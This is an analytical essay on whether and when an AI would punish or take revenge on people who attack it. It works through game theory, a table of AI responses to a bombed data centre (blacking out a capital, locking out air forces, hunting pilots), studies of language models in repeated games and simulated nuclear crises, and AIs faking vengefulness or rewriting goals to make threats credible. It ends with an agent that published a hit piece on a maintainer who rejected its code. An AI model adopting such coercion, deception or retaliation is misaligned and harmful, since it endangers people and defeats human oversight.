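Hurting people who have attacked an AI can help it reach its goal if this changes what they, or others who are watching, do next. Retaliation comes too late to prevent the AI's losses, as a pre-emptive attack can, and it can't reverse them.

### Four answers to a destroyed data centre

Suppose a government bombs a data centre where an AI runs some of its copies. The AI survives because it has copies elsewhere, but it has lost computers it was using for its goal. It could just rebuild somewhere safer. If it acts against people instead, what it does depends on its reason:

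| Response | What the AI does | Target | Would it act in secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Destroys bombers that another country is preparing for a second raid | Whoever is likely to attack next | Yes |
| Incapacitation | Locks every air force out of its own computers, hurting nobody | Anyone able to attack | Yes |
| Punishment | Blacks out the attacker's capital for a week and announces why | The attacker, in front of possible imitators | No |
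| Revenge | Tracks down the pilots years later | The people who did it | Yes |

For pre-emption and incapacitation, the government's raid on the AI matters only as evidence of who is dangerous. Punishment doesn't have to make anyone less able to attack. If the AI punishes the raid with a blackout that grounds no aircraft, the government could bomb it again the next day, so the punishment works only if the government decides not to.

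Punishment that serves a goal can look the same from the outside as revenge. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. Its *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* finds clear theoretical reasons to punish those who harm you if you expect to deal with them again, but says researchers still need good tests to tell the two motives apart. One sign would be whether the AI stops when punishing can no longer achieve anything.

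### The condition for punishment to pay

Let c be what the AI gives up now by punishing people, compared with its best alternative, such as quietly rebuilding. It then expects a series of encounters in which people either attack its machines or leave them alone. The AI gains b each time they leave the machines alone. If the punishment raises the chance that they do so by d, it raises the AI's expected gain from each later encounter by d × b.

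With a discount factor of g, the AI values these gains today at d × b × (g + g² + g³ + …). The sum in brackets equals g/(1 − g), so punishment pays if

c < d × b × g/(1 − g)

Suppose c is 10, b is 2 and g is 0.9. Then g/(1 − g) is 9, and d must be more than 10/18, or about 0.56. If people would otherwise have complied 20% of the time, the punishment has to raise that to at least 76%. The threshold depends heavily on the AI's patience:

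| Discount factor | g/(1 − g) | d must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.25, which is impossible |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.05 |

The number of encounters left matters as much as patience. If only three are left, the AI gains at most 3 × 2 = 6 from punishing, even if it doesn't discount the future and the punishment turns certain attack into certain compliance. That is less than the 10 it gives up, so punishing leaves it worse off. A fast-growing AI might be in this position if it expects to be out of people's reach within a few encounters, since it would then have little use for a reputation among them.

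People also forget, and governments change. If the effect of the punishment shrank by a fifth with each encounter, the AI could gain at most about 6.4 in the main example, and punishment would again never be worthwhile.

Having more potential attackers see the punishment has the opposite effect. If five governments instead of one were each deciding every period whether to attack, and the punishment deterred all of them equally, d would only have to exceed 0.11. An AI with many potential enemies therefore has more reason to punish one of them to deter the others.

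But several AIs might benefit from the same punishment, and each would prefer that another carry it out. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models in a game with paid punishment, calls this a second-order dilemma. In the main example, if two AIs shared the benefit equally, neither would gain enough to punish alone.

The most important number is d, and it could easily be zero. People comply with a threat only if they expect to be better off for it. If an AI's factories are going to ruin the world's farmland anyway, people have nothing to lose by bombing another data centre. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about legal penalties for AIs, with the roles reversed. So an AI that wants to deter people has to leave them something worth keeping if they comply, and they have to believe that it will.

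### Why a threat can unravel

The formula takes d as given, but it isn't obvious why a punishment should impress anyone. The economist Reinhard Selten (1978) examined this problem in *The Chain Store Paradox*. He imagined a company with shops in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the company can then tolerate the rival or start a price war:

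| What happens in a town | The company gets | The rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The rival opens, and the company tolerates it | 2 | 2 |
| The rival opens, and the company starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, the company has no later rivals to scare off, so it will choose a payoff of 2 over 0, and the rival, knowing this, will open a shop. Fighting in the 19th town therefore can't deter the 20th rival, so the company has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning works backwards to the first town, so all 20 rivals open shops and the company never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he accepted the logic but still expected that, in practice, fighting the first few rivals would scare off the rest.

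An AI could face the same problem if everyone knew when people would lose their last chance to harm it. Suppose it planned to move all its machines beyond their reach on a known date. It would gain nothing by punishing the last attack before then, so a threat to punish that attack would be empty and, reasoning backward, so would every earlier threat. The problem disappears if nobody knows which encounter will be the last, because this reasoning has to start from a known last encounter.

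It also disappears if onlookers are slightly unsure what kind of agent they face. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson changed the story so that rivals think there is a small chance that the company likes price wars. An ordinary company then has a reason to fight early on, because giving in even once would show everyone that it is ordinary.

In their model, even a small suspicion that an AI retaliates for the sake of retaliating can deter most attacks. Suppose 100 groups of people decide, one after another, whether to attack an AI. A group that attacks gains half a unit if the AI does nothing and loses half a unit if it retaliates. The AI gains more each time a group stays away than it loses by retaliating once. When n groups are left to decide, including the current one, that group stays away if it thinks the chance that the AI retaliates for the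 sake of retaliating is more than 0.5ⁿ. When n is 7, that is about 0.8%. So if every group starts with a suspicion of 1%, the first 94 leave the AI alone, and only the last six might attack.

People who have grown up with stories about vengeful machines might well start out thinking there is more than a 1% chance that an AI is vengeful. But they might also be able to find out whether it is. If they had a copy of the AI, they could stage thousands of attacks on it and watch how it responded, which no rival could do with a chain of shops. An AI that never retaliated in these tests would lose its reputation for vengeance before it needed it, unless it recognised the tests and pretended to be vengeful, or actually became vengeful.

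### Three levels of power

A stronger AI can punish people more safely, but it can also disable them more easily. The table below compares the two options for AIs of different strengths. As before, b is 2 and g is 0.9. People comply 20% of the time if the AI does nothing, 80% if it punishes them and always if it disables them. Punishment is then worth 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 to the AI, and disabling people is worth 0.8 × 18 = 14.4. What each option takes from the AI is invented to show the pattern:

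| The AI | Loss from punishing | Loss from disabling | Net result of punishing | Net result of disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to punish safely | 20 | 60 | −9.2 | −45.6 |
| Able to hurt people but not to disable them, except at a ruinous price | 10 | 40 | +0.8 | −25.6 |
| Able to disable people at will | 1 | 2 | +9.8 | +12.4 |

The weak AI would give up 10 by punishing, as would the AI in the middle row, but it also runs a 10% risk of a counter-attack that destroys machines worth 100 to it. It does best to put up with the attack and hide. The middle AI does best to punish. The strongest AI could gain a great deal by punishing, but it gains more by making attacks impossible.

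These numbers support the view that punishment is useful mainly to AIs of intermediate power. Disabling people is better than punishing them if the additional effort is less than 3.6 units, the amount the AI loses from attacks that punishment fails to prevent. As an AI becomes more powerful, both options become easier and the difference between them shrinks, so at some point disabling people becomes the better choice.

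Christiano remarked that weak AIs, meaning weak compared with superintelligences, may make and carry out threats to get people to back down, which fits this pattern. An AI belongs in the middle row if it can carry out a threat that would kill many people but still needs people to back down.

The middle stage may also be short, which gives the AI less reason to punish. If it expects to reach the bottom row within three encounters, it gains too little from its reputation, by the earlier calculation, and would do better to protect its machines and wait. Punishment makes most sense for an AI that expects to stay in the middle stage for a long time, for example because rival AIs or a shortage of robots hold it back.

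Even a weak AI can sometimes make a threat it could easily carry out, such as releasing a damaging email, as in Anthropic's blackmail tests. Such threats usually work against an individual but not against a government.

Even a very strong AI might want something that only willing people can provide. Disabling people stops them from attacking, but it doesn't make them repair a power station. An AI that rules through workers, or taxes them as in Thompson's model, could use punishment to stop strikes. Its reason to punish people therefore depends less on being able to hurt them than on still needing them to make certain choices. This reason also disappears once machines can do all the work.

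A powerful AI might also punish people to impress other AIs. This seems a weak reason, because defeating a much weaker opponent is easy and reveals little about how the AI would do against an equal. Other AIs might learn something from how much the AI was willing to give up to retaliate, but only if it had to give up a lot.

### What punishing can set off

Counter-attack is the most obvious danger, and it is greatest when punishment is otherwise most useful, because an AI that can't disable people has to leave them able to hit back. In the main example, an extra 8% chance of losing machines worth 100 would raise the total the AI gives up from 10 to 18. Punishment would then not be worthwhile even if it guaranteed compliance.

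The AI could also lose allies. Companies and governments that sell it chips or electricity might stop after seeing a capital city lose power. If the AI loses just 1 unit of trade in every later encounter, the total loss is worth 9 units today, and punishment is never worthwhile in the main example. A neutral AI might also side with the humans because it thinks it could be the next target.

Punishment also reveals the AI's intentions, because people have to know who punished them and why. An AI that had seemed harmless would show that it had its own plans and was prepared to hurt people for them. It would also show what it could do. If it blacked out a city, engineers would look for the weakness it had used and repair it, so the AI might not be able to carry out the same threat again. For an AI that still depends on people and is trying to look safe, revealing all this could do more damage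 than losing a data centre.

The AI could also punish the wrong people. If one country attacked the AI and tricked it into blaming another, the AI would hurt an innocent government, and other governments would learn that leaving the AI alone did not protect them.

An experiment with people suggests that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits even in a simple game. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, had 104 students in the Boston area play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for real money. After each round there was a three-in-four chance of another. In some sessions, players had three options in each round:

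- cooperate, which meant paying 1 unit so that the other player got 2 (or 3, in another version);
- defect, which meant gaining 1 unit and taking 1 from the other player;
- punish, which meant paying 1 unit so that the other player lost 4.

In some sessions players could only cooperate or defect, and in others they could also pay to punish each other. Players cooperated more often when punishment was available, but they didn't earn more on average. Those who punished most tended to earn least. The most successful players usually answered defection by defecting, which hurt the other player less than punishment but cost nothing.

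Even in this game, punishment had to change a partner's behavior considerably to be worthwhile. A player who punished instead of defecting gave up 2 units, the 1 they paid to punish and the 1 they would have gained by defecting. In the version where cooperation gave the other player 2 units, a partner's switch from defecting to cooperating was worth 3 units a round, or 9 over the three more rounds the pair could expect. Punishment therefore had to make the partner at least 22 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defection did. It often seems to have led to retaliation instead, with each act of punishment taking 4 units from the other player.

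This is good evidence that punishing an equal can be a mistake, but it leaves out two things that could make punishment more worthwhile for an AI. The players were anonymous and changed partners, so they couldn't build a reputation among onlookers. They were also equally strong, whereas an AI might be able to hurt people in ways they couldn't return. But like the successful players, an AI can stop dealing with those who attack it instead of spending resources to hurt them.

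### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have tested how language models respond to being wronged, mostly with the prisoner's dilemma. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it after the defection.

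The scoring explains GPT-4's retaliation more simply than a grudge does, because defecting against a player who cooperates earns the most points in a prisoner's dilemma. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round and earned more points. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started to cooperate again in the third round. So GPT-4 could forgive, and retaliating had never required it to give up points.

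Later models differed more from one another. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and, in one tournament, Anthropic played against ten standard strategies. These included tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, and Grim Trigger, which defects in every round after the other player first defects. Strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each.

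In most of the tournaments, the chance that a match would end after each round was 10% or 25%, and in one it was 75%. Players could therefore expect an average of about nine, three or one-third more rounds, which corresponds to a g of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25 in the condition for punishment to be worthwhile. The models' written reasons often mentioned how long the game was likely to last. In one match with a 25% chance of ending, Google's Gemini defected against a fairly forgiving opponent, partly because there might not be many rounds left.

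Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Gemini exploited players who cooperated and retaliated against those who defected. OpenAI's models went on cooperating even when this worked out very badly for them. Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after being exploited. All of these were small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, prompted to maximise their score. The differences suggest that training affects how readily a model retaliates, but the game couldn't show whether a model would give up points just to hurt someone.

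Public goods games could test this, because some versions let players pay to punish one another. They can also show whether players reason backwards from a known last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a version in which four players each get 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group gains but the giver loses. People usually start by giving about half their tokens and give less over time, but they give more if they can pay to punish one another.

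Teo, an independent researcher, tested models of six sizes from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds. They cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't defect in the last round when they knew it was the last. They therefore seemed to have learned that long games call for cooperation, but they didn't seem to work backwards from the end as Selten's company does.

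If an AI reasons like this, Selten's paradox doesn't protect against its threats, because it won't notice that carrying them out has become pointless. More capable models may behave differently. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models did switch to defecting in the last round, and other studies in which models trained to reason at length contributed less to the common pot. Such models might also be less willing to give something up to punish others, since punishing for the group's benefit is a kind of contribution.

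### Simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's later paper, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), moved from abstract games to simulated nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, announced its own intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's cities.

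The models often threatened each other, but the threats usually didn't work. Opponents made a less aggressive move on the next turn after only 27% of the 285 explicit threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). Carrying out a threat didn't obviously help. After a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent backed off in just 4 of 28 cases. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

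This doesn't measure d, although it seems to be strong evidence that punishment fails. To measure d, we would need to know how often opponents would have backed off without a threat. If that rate was also 27%, the threats achieved nothing, and if it was zero, d would be 0.27, less than half of what punishment needed in the main example. The figures also cover only the next turn, so they would miss any slower effect of a threat.

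The game's rules discouraged backing off. Whichever side acted more aggressively on a turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. In one scenario, the models were told that allies would desert a leader who looked weak. In another, the declining power was told that backing down would bring challenges from all over the world. Claude, playing that power against a copy of itself, argued that if it gave in, every rival would learn that pressure worked. Claude's reasoning matches that of Selten's company in its first town, but much of it came from the instructions.

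GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, because it kept showing restraint and its opponents took advantage. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini concluded that it was bluffing. GPT-5.2 then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war.

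In Selten's story, the company stops fighting as the end approaches. GPT-5.2 instead escalated as the deadline approached, because it was behind, escalation gained territory, and whoever held more territory at the deadline would win. It was not trying to punish anyone. The example shows that a known end can also remove an AI's reason to look harmless. This pattern is more worrying than retaliation for people dealing with a patient AI that is waiting until it no longer needs them.

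Reliable threats seemed more useful than unpredictable ones, though with so few games this could be chance. Gemini, which described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, did roughly what it had announced only 50% of the time and won 4 of its 12 games against other models. Claude did roughly what it had announced 72% of the time and won 8 of 12. But Claude was reliable mainly when little was at stake. Once it reached the nuclear options, it usually did more than it had announced.

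A much larger study found less violence. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a government in 151 situations, 76 of them involving possible nuclear escalation. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, varied which country the model was advising and how they described the danger. They gave each model every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

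In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of its answers. Almost all of these were threats. No model recommended a strike in more than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in Payne's games every time there was a deadline. Much of the difference is probably due to the set-up, since a model answering a single question doesn't have to decide what to do when the other side ignores its threat.

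The answers also changed between runs for no good reason. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An AI this inconsistent would struggle to deter anyone, because people could not tell what would provoke it or whether backing down would help. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. They also had no human answers for comparison.

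Role-play of this kind can show that models can use the arguments about credibility and reputation, and that changing the rules or wording can make the same model act much more aggressively. It is poor evidence about what an AI would do for its own ends. The models were playing governments and had nothing of their own at stake, and their training data included a great deal about the Cold War. Their opponents were imaginary states or other models, not people who had damaged something the model needed.

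A better test would let a model give up something it values to harm someone who had wrecked its work, while the researchers varied whether the culprit could do it again and whether anyone else would find out. A model that punished only to reach its goal would stop making that sacrifice when neither was true.

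## How an AI could come to want revenge

Suppose an AI wants only to calculate the digits of pi, and people it will never deal with again destroy one of its data centres. Hunting them down would use machines that could be calculating, and it wouldn't bring back the machines it lost, so the AI would keep calculating instead.

People often take revenge even when they gain nothing from it. One explanation is that wanting revenge can benefit an agent even though taking it doesn't. Another is that the process that shapes a mind can produce the desire by accident.

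### A temper that pays until somebody tests it

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who make threats would rather not carry them out when the time comes, so an opponent who knows this can ignore them. Someone who visibly can no longer back down is harder to ignore. Schelling concluded that being perfectly rational isn't always an advantage if everyone can see that you are.

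Robert Frank, also an economist, applied this to emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In his example, Jones has a $200 briefcase that Smith wants to steal. Taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Smith thinks Jones cares only about money, he will steal the briefcase. If he thinks Jones would go to court out of anger, he will leave it alone, and Jones never loses the $300. Jones benefits from his temper because Smith expects it to make him go to court even against his own interests.

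The same reasoning works for an AI. Say that an attack would take 100 units from it. The chance of an attack is 30% if people think the AI would do nothing and 10% if they think it would take revenge. A desire for revenge then saves the AI 20 units on average. It also means that the AI will have to take revenge 10% of the time, so the desire pays if each act of revenge uses up less than 200 units. In general, it pays if

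(a − a′) × L > a′ × R

where a and a′ are the chances of an attack without and with the desire, L is the loss from an attack, and R is what the AI gives up by taking revenge. If the desire reduced the chance of an attack only to 25%, R would have to be below 20. Mistakes matter too. If the AI also wrongly thought that someone had attacked it 10% of the time, it would take revenge twice as often as in the first case, and R would have to be below 100.

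The philosopher David Gauthier went further in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that if intending to retaliate is the best plan overall, it is also rational to retaliate when the threat has failed. Many philosophers accept that the intention can be useful but deny that it is rational to act on it after the threat fails. Once an attack has happened, the intention has already failed to deter it, and retaliating only adds to the loss. An agent that accepts this reasoning can't just decide in advance to retaliate, because it knows that it will change its mind. It needs something to hold it to the plan, as anger does for Jones.

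The anger also has to be visible. If Smith doesn't know about it, he steals the briefcase, and Jones's temper only leaves him with the cost of going to court. If anyone could fake a temper, Smith would have no reason to believe Jones's was real. Frank answers that emotions show in ways people can't easily control, such as blushing or a change of voice, and that a person's character becomes known over the years. These signs only need to be more reliable than guesswork.

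An angry message from an AI is very weak evidence of what it wants, because an AI can write an angry message as easily as a polite one. It also has no facial expressions that might reveal its motives.

### Rewriting a goal to make a threat believable

An AI might be able to bind itself in a way that people can't. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the idea of an AI adding a desire for revenge to its own goals, which Omohundro credits to Shulman.

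In one thought experiment, a woman called Alice can be nice or mean to an AI, which threatens to punish her if she is mean. Punishing her afterwards would waste resources, so Alice ignores the threat. Now suppose the AI visibly changes its goals so that breaking its word would be very bad for it. Alice believes the new threat and is nice, and the AI gets more of what it originally wanted.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI's best plan under its old goals can include changing them, not just acting like a vengeful agent while keeping them, because other agents may respond to the goals themselves. Their example is a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you unless your goals really change.

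They think three conditions account for most cases in which an AI would want to do this:

- It expects to do better, judged by its old goals, after the change.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can see at least part of its goals.

The formula above covers a single possible attack, but a goal would last beyond it. An AI that protects its goals against change would also protect its desire for revenge, and might keep spending resources on revenge long after deterrence stopped being useful. It could set the desire to expire, but attackers could then wait until it did. Miller and colleagues suggest a clause forbidding any later change that would be worse according to the AI's original goals, though they admit that other agents may trust an AI with such a clause less.

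The AI would also have to define what it should avenge. Miller and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in writing a rule against giving in to blackmail that doesn't also apply to a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An AI with a badly written revenge rule might treat a technician who switched off a server for repairs as an attacker.

Stubbornness also works badly when both sides are stubborn. If two agents have to agree how to split $100, one that can't bear to get less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing. Two vengeful AIs could similarly ruin each other over a small dispute.

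Miller and colleagues expect that an AI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably not change its goals. A weak AI, by contrast, cares how people treat it, but people might switch it off if it became vengeful. The paper opens with a story about a weak AI that wants only paperclips and has worried its programmers. It changes its goals to give half the weight to what the programmers want, and later gives equal weight to paperclips, the programmers' welfare and human flourishing.

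So by the same argument, an AI can end up kinder when people have more power than it does. A desire for revenge is more useful to an AI that people can hurt but can't easily stop.

**Visible goals** are the hardest condition to meet at present. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show others its code, or let an independent program inspect the code and report only the goals. But the code of today's leading systems doesn't list their goals. Whatever goals these systems have depend on billions of numbers set by training, which researchers can only partly interpret.

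An AI could take revenge at a loss to show that it wants revenge, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a company that doesn't enjoy fighting still fights early on to make rivals think it does. And if people are deterred by just suspecting that the AI is vengeful, it can pretend to be vengeful and keep its old goals. Miller and colleagues agree that fooling others would be better for the AI than really changing. It might also change its goals temporarily and hide a virus near its code that would later restore the old ones. Anyone who thought of this would find the change less convincing.

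If people could instead read an AI's goals reliably, they would see it adding a desire for revenge, and its developers would have an excellent reason to shut it down at once. The plan can therefore work only if people can read the AI's goals but can no longer control its behaviour. Two AIs that could inspect each other seem more likely to meet these conditions than an AI and a human government.

The AI must also be able to change some of its goals without damaging the others, and it must have no easier way to make its threats believable. It could instead build a separate machine that retaliated automatically. This would let the AI keep its own goals, although the retaliation would harm people about as much. The AI would still have to convince the people it threatened that it couldn't turn the machine off.

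Even the ability to rewrite its goals could make an AI less credible. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI caught bluffing could rewrite itself to make its next threat believable, so it would have less reason to protect its reputation and others would trust that reputation less. If people knew the AI could rewrite itself but hadn't, they might suspect its threats were empty. Miller and colleagues compare this to a defendant who could cast a spell to make himself tell the truth, but doesn't.

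### Four ways training could produce spite

An AI might also come to want revenge without deciding to. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways training could produce spite.

**Commitment.** Developers might train agents by having them play one another and copying those that score best. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one driver can tell that the other would enjoy a crash, the first swerves and the second wins. Training could therefore favour a spiteful agent for the same reason that Jones benefits from his temper, without anyone planning it. But the Center cites theoretical work by Dekel and colleagues in which selection doesn't favour such preferences if other players can't observe them.

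**A stand-in for reward.** If developers keep only the agent with the highest score, hurting a rival can be as useful as doing well. In a contest between two agents, taking two points from the other helps an agent win as much as gaining two. An agent could come to want its rivals to do badly as an end in itself. This pressure should be weaker in a contest among a hundred agents, where hurting one rival leaves 98 others. It would also produce general hostility more than revenge, because the agent benefits from hurting even rivals that have done nothing wrong.

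**Imitation.** An AI that learns to copy people will see them retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, and wanting to retaliate may be an effective way to copy that behavior. This route seems the most relevant to language models, which learn from human writing, including a lot of writing about grudges. But people also write about forgiveness, and a model can describe an angry person without becoming angry itself.

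**Faulty generalisation.** Training can teach a rule that works during training but fails elsewhere. For example, two agents might cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. As long as neither betrays the other, neither punishes, so nothing in training corrects the excessive punishment. Such an agent might never forgive a person's first mistake. The Center adds that wanting to hurt wrongdoers may be easier to learn than working out when punishment would deter them.

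Spite can make peace harder even if nobody has done anything yet. In Salib and Goldstein's example of an evenly matched war, each side expects to get 40% of all resources by fighting, so it would accept any larger share in a deal. If the AI dislikes people having a unit of resources as much as it likes having one itself, it will demand more than 50%. A deal is still possible, but people would keep less than half. If people feel the same way about the AI, both sides demand more than half and no deal is possible.

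### Human revenge and deterrence

If evolution gave people a desire for revenge because it deterred attackers, we might expect them to take revenge mostly when it would deter someone. The evidence doesn't fit this well. The Center quotes a 2019 review by the psychologists Joshua Jackson, Virginia Choi and Michele Gelfand, which reports that people often say they want to deter, and feel better if their revenge has changed something for the better. But several findings suggest that they think of this reason afterwards:

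- When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another.
- In economic games, they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.
- Vengeful people often feel *less* safe from future harm than others do.

The review concludes that deterrence may be among the weakest of the immediate causes of revenge.

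This is good evidence against the idea that people calculate before they retaliate, but much weaker evidence against Frank, who thinks anger deters precisely when it doesn't depend on calculation. If Jones always checked whether going to court would prevent later thefts, a thief about to leave town could safely rob him. The finding about safety is also hard to interpret, since living somewhere dangerous could make people both vengeful and afraid.

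The Center thinks that vengefulness may have spread beyond the situations where it was useful, or may have causes other than deterrence. For example, some religions have taught that sinners will suffer forever, which is hard to explain as a measured response to wrongdoing. If evolution could produce a desire that extends beyond the situations where it is useful, training might do the same. An AI that imitated people would also learn a form of revenge that was already poorly suited to deterrence.

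An AI would probably not learn to hate everyone. The Center says that few humans have a general desire to do great harm to others, while people everywhere want to punish perceived wrongdoing.

### Could developers train it out?

The Center suggests several changes to training. Developers could score agents on how well they do instead of on whether they beat others. They could remove some win-or-lose games, filter out examples of people retaliating, and reward agents for helping one another. They could also look for situations that provoke spite and train the AI to respond differently.

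Some of this might be easy, but the Center is not confident that it would work. Such changes would matter most if developers had failed to give the AI the goals they intended, but they would still need some influence over this one part of its goals.

How developers could keep an AI from wanting revenge depends on how training forms goals. Habits that an AI picks up early might become its final goals. Developers would then have to predict which habits their training would produce and what goals those habits would lead to. An early habit of hurting rivals, for example, might turn into a quite different goal. Alternatively, the early stages might hardly matter, and the AI's goals might depend on what the training rewards and what kinds of goals the system tends to learn. Changing the rewards could then help, unless the AI tended to form some unrelated goal and pretend to share the one its developers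 wanted.

Developers would also need tests for spite, which researchers still lack. They couldn't just train an AI never to punish anyone, because others could easily cheat such an AI.

Removing spite could do some harm, because rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they thought was less likely to fight. The Center expects this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not be able to see the change. This is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for becoming vengeful in the first place, since a desire for revenge gives an AI little protection if others can't see it. The Center concludes that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

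### Roko's AI

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko suggested that a benevolent future superintelligence might punish people who had known about the dangers facing humanity but hadn't given everything they could to bring about a good outcome, including the creation of the AI itself. If fear of punishment made people contribute more, the AI would arrive sooner or be more likely to arrive, and could save more lives. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea for several years. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills people who look at it, because the threat was aimed only at those who had thought about it.

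By the time the AI exists, however, everyone has already helped or failed to help, so hurting someone in 2060 can't increase what they gave in 2010. The AI also no longer needs donors, so it has no reason to use punishment to influence future ones.

A prior commitment could change this, but the AI would have to make it before people decided whether to help, when it didn't yet exist. It can't meet Miller and colleagues' conditions, because it has no goals to show people while their choices still matter, and once it is powerful it no longer cares how they treat it. Its developers could make the commitment instead, by announcing that they were building an AI that would punish everyone who hadn't helped. The threat would then be believable, but it would also give everyone else a strong reason to stop them.

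Roko's argument relied on a different idea of rational choice, similar to the one behind acausal trade. Suppose people in 2010 could predict exactly what the AI would do. If it would punish them for not helping, they would foresee this and help. Some decision theorists think an AI should therefore act as if it were choosing what people had already predicted, even though it can't affect the past.

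But people in 2010 couldn't inspect an AI that nobody had designed. Any fear they felt came from a post on a website, and would have been the same whether or not the real AI later punished anyone. So punishment would gain the AI nothing, even under this theory. People could also imagine an AI that punished everyone who *had* helped to build a rival, and they would have no more reason to fear one of these AIs than the other. Ignoring such a threat may be the best response, since an AI has no reason to threaten people who don't respond.

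To deter current rebels, an AI might still jail people who had campaigned against it years before, but that would be ordinary punishment, not revenge.

### Mistreatment and grievance

People might one day treat an AI in ways it could resent, such as by deceiving it, deleting copies of it, or making it suffer, if it can suffer. Whether this would give it a reason to retaliate depends on its goals.

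Omohundro's chess robot loses nothing if its owner insults it. If the owner keeps switching it off in the middle of games, it has a reason to move away, make a deal or disable the owner, but no reason to want the owner to suffer. If it can play undisturbed from then on, it no longer has a reason to do anything about the owner.

Even if an AI has no desire for revenge, past mistreatment is still evidence of how people will treat it in the future. If people have broken ten promises to it, it has reason to expect them to break the next one. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a long record of broken promises could leave the AI with too little trust to prefer trade to war, which would make war more likely.

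Believing that someone has wronged it isn't enough to make an AI retaliate. Dung's paperclip maximiser could write good ethics papers without being moved by them, and it could similarly compile an accurate list of everything people had done to it and go on making paperclips. To retaliate as an end in itself, it would need a desire to repay wrongs.

An AI seems most likely to come to want revenge through imitation. Stories about mistreated servants and machines often end in revenge, and a language model has learned from many of them. It could act out the same story without suffering, if it recognised that its situation was similar. An AI that did suffer might only want the suffering to stop.

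Treating AIs better from now on would remove their reason to fear what people might do next and give them fewer wrongs to avenge. But it wouldn't satisfy an AI that wanted revenge for what people had already done.

### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

The clearest recent case of an AI agent apparently retaliating against someone involves Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used graphing program. In February 2026 he closed a code change proposed by an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take part in any new contribution. The agent then published an attack on his character, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

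The agent had looked through his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent claimed in its post that he had rejected the code because he felt threatened and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom". The agent linked to the attack under the rejected code, accused him of prejudice and told him to judge the code instead of the coder. It later published an apology but kept proposing changes to other projects.

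The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an AI a personality and leave it to work on its own. A file called SOUL.md describes the personality, and the agent can edit that file. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints Shambaugh's post about the operator's account. The operator called the project a kind of social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" but left it running for six days.

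The SOUL.md file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down", and not to be an asshole. The operator didn't know when the instruction not to stand down was added, so the agent may have written it.

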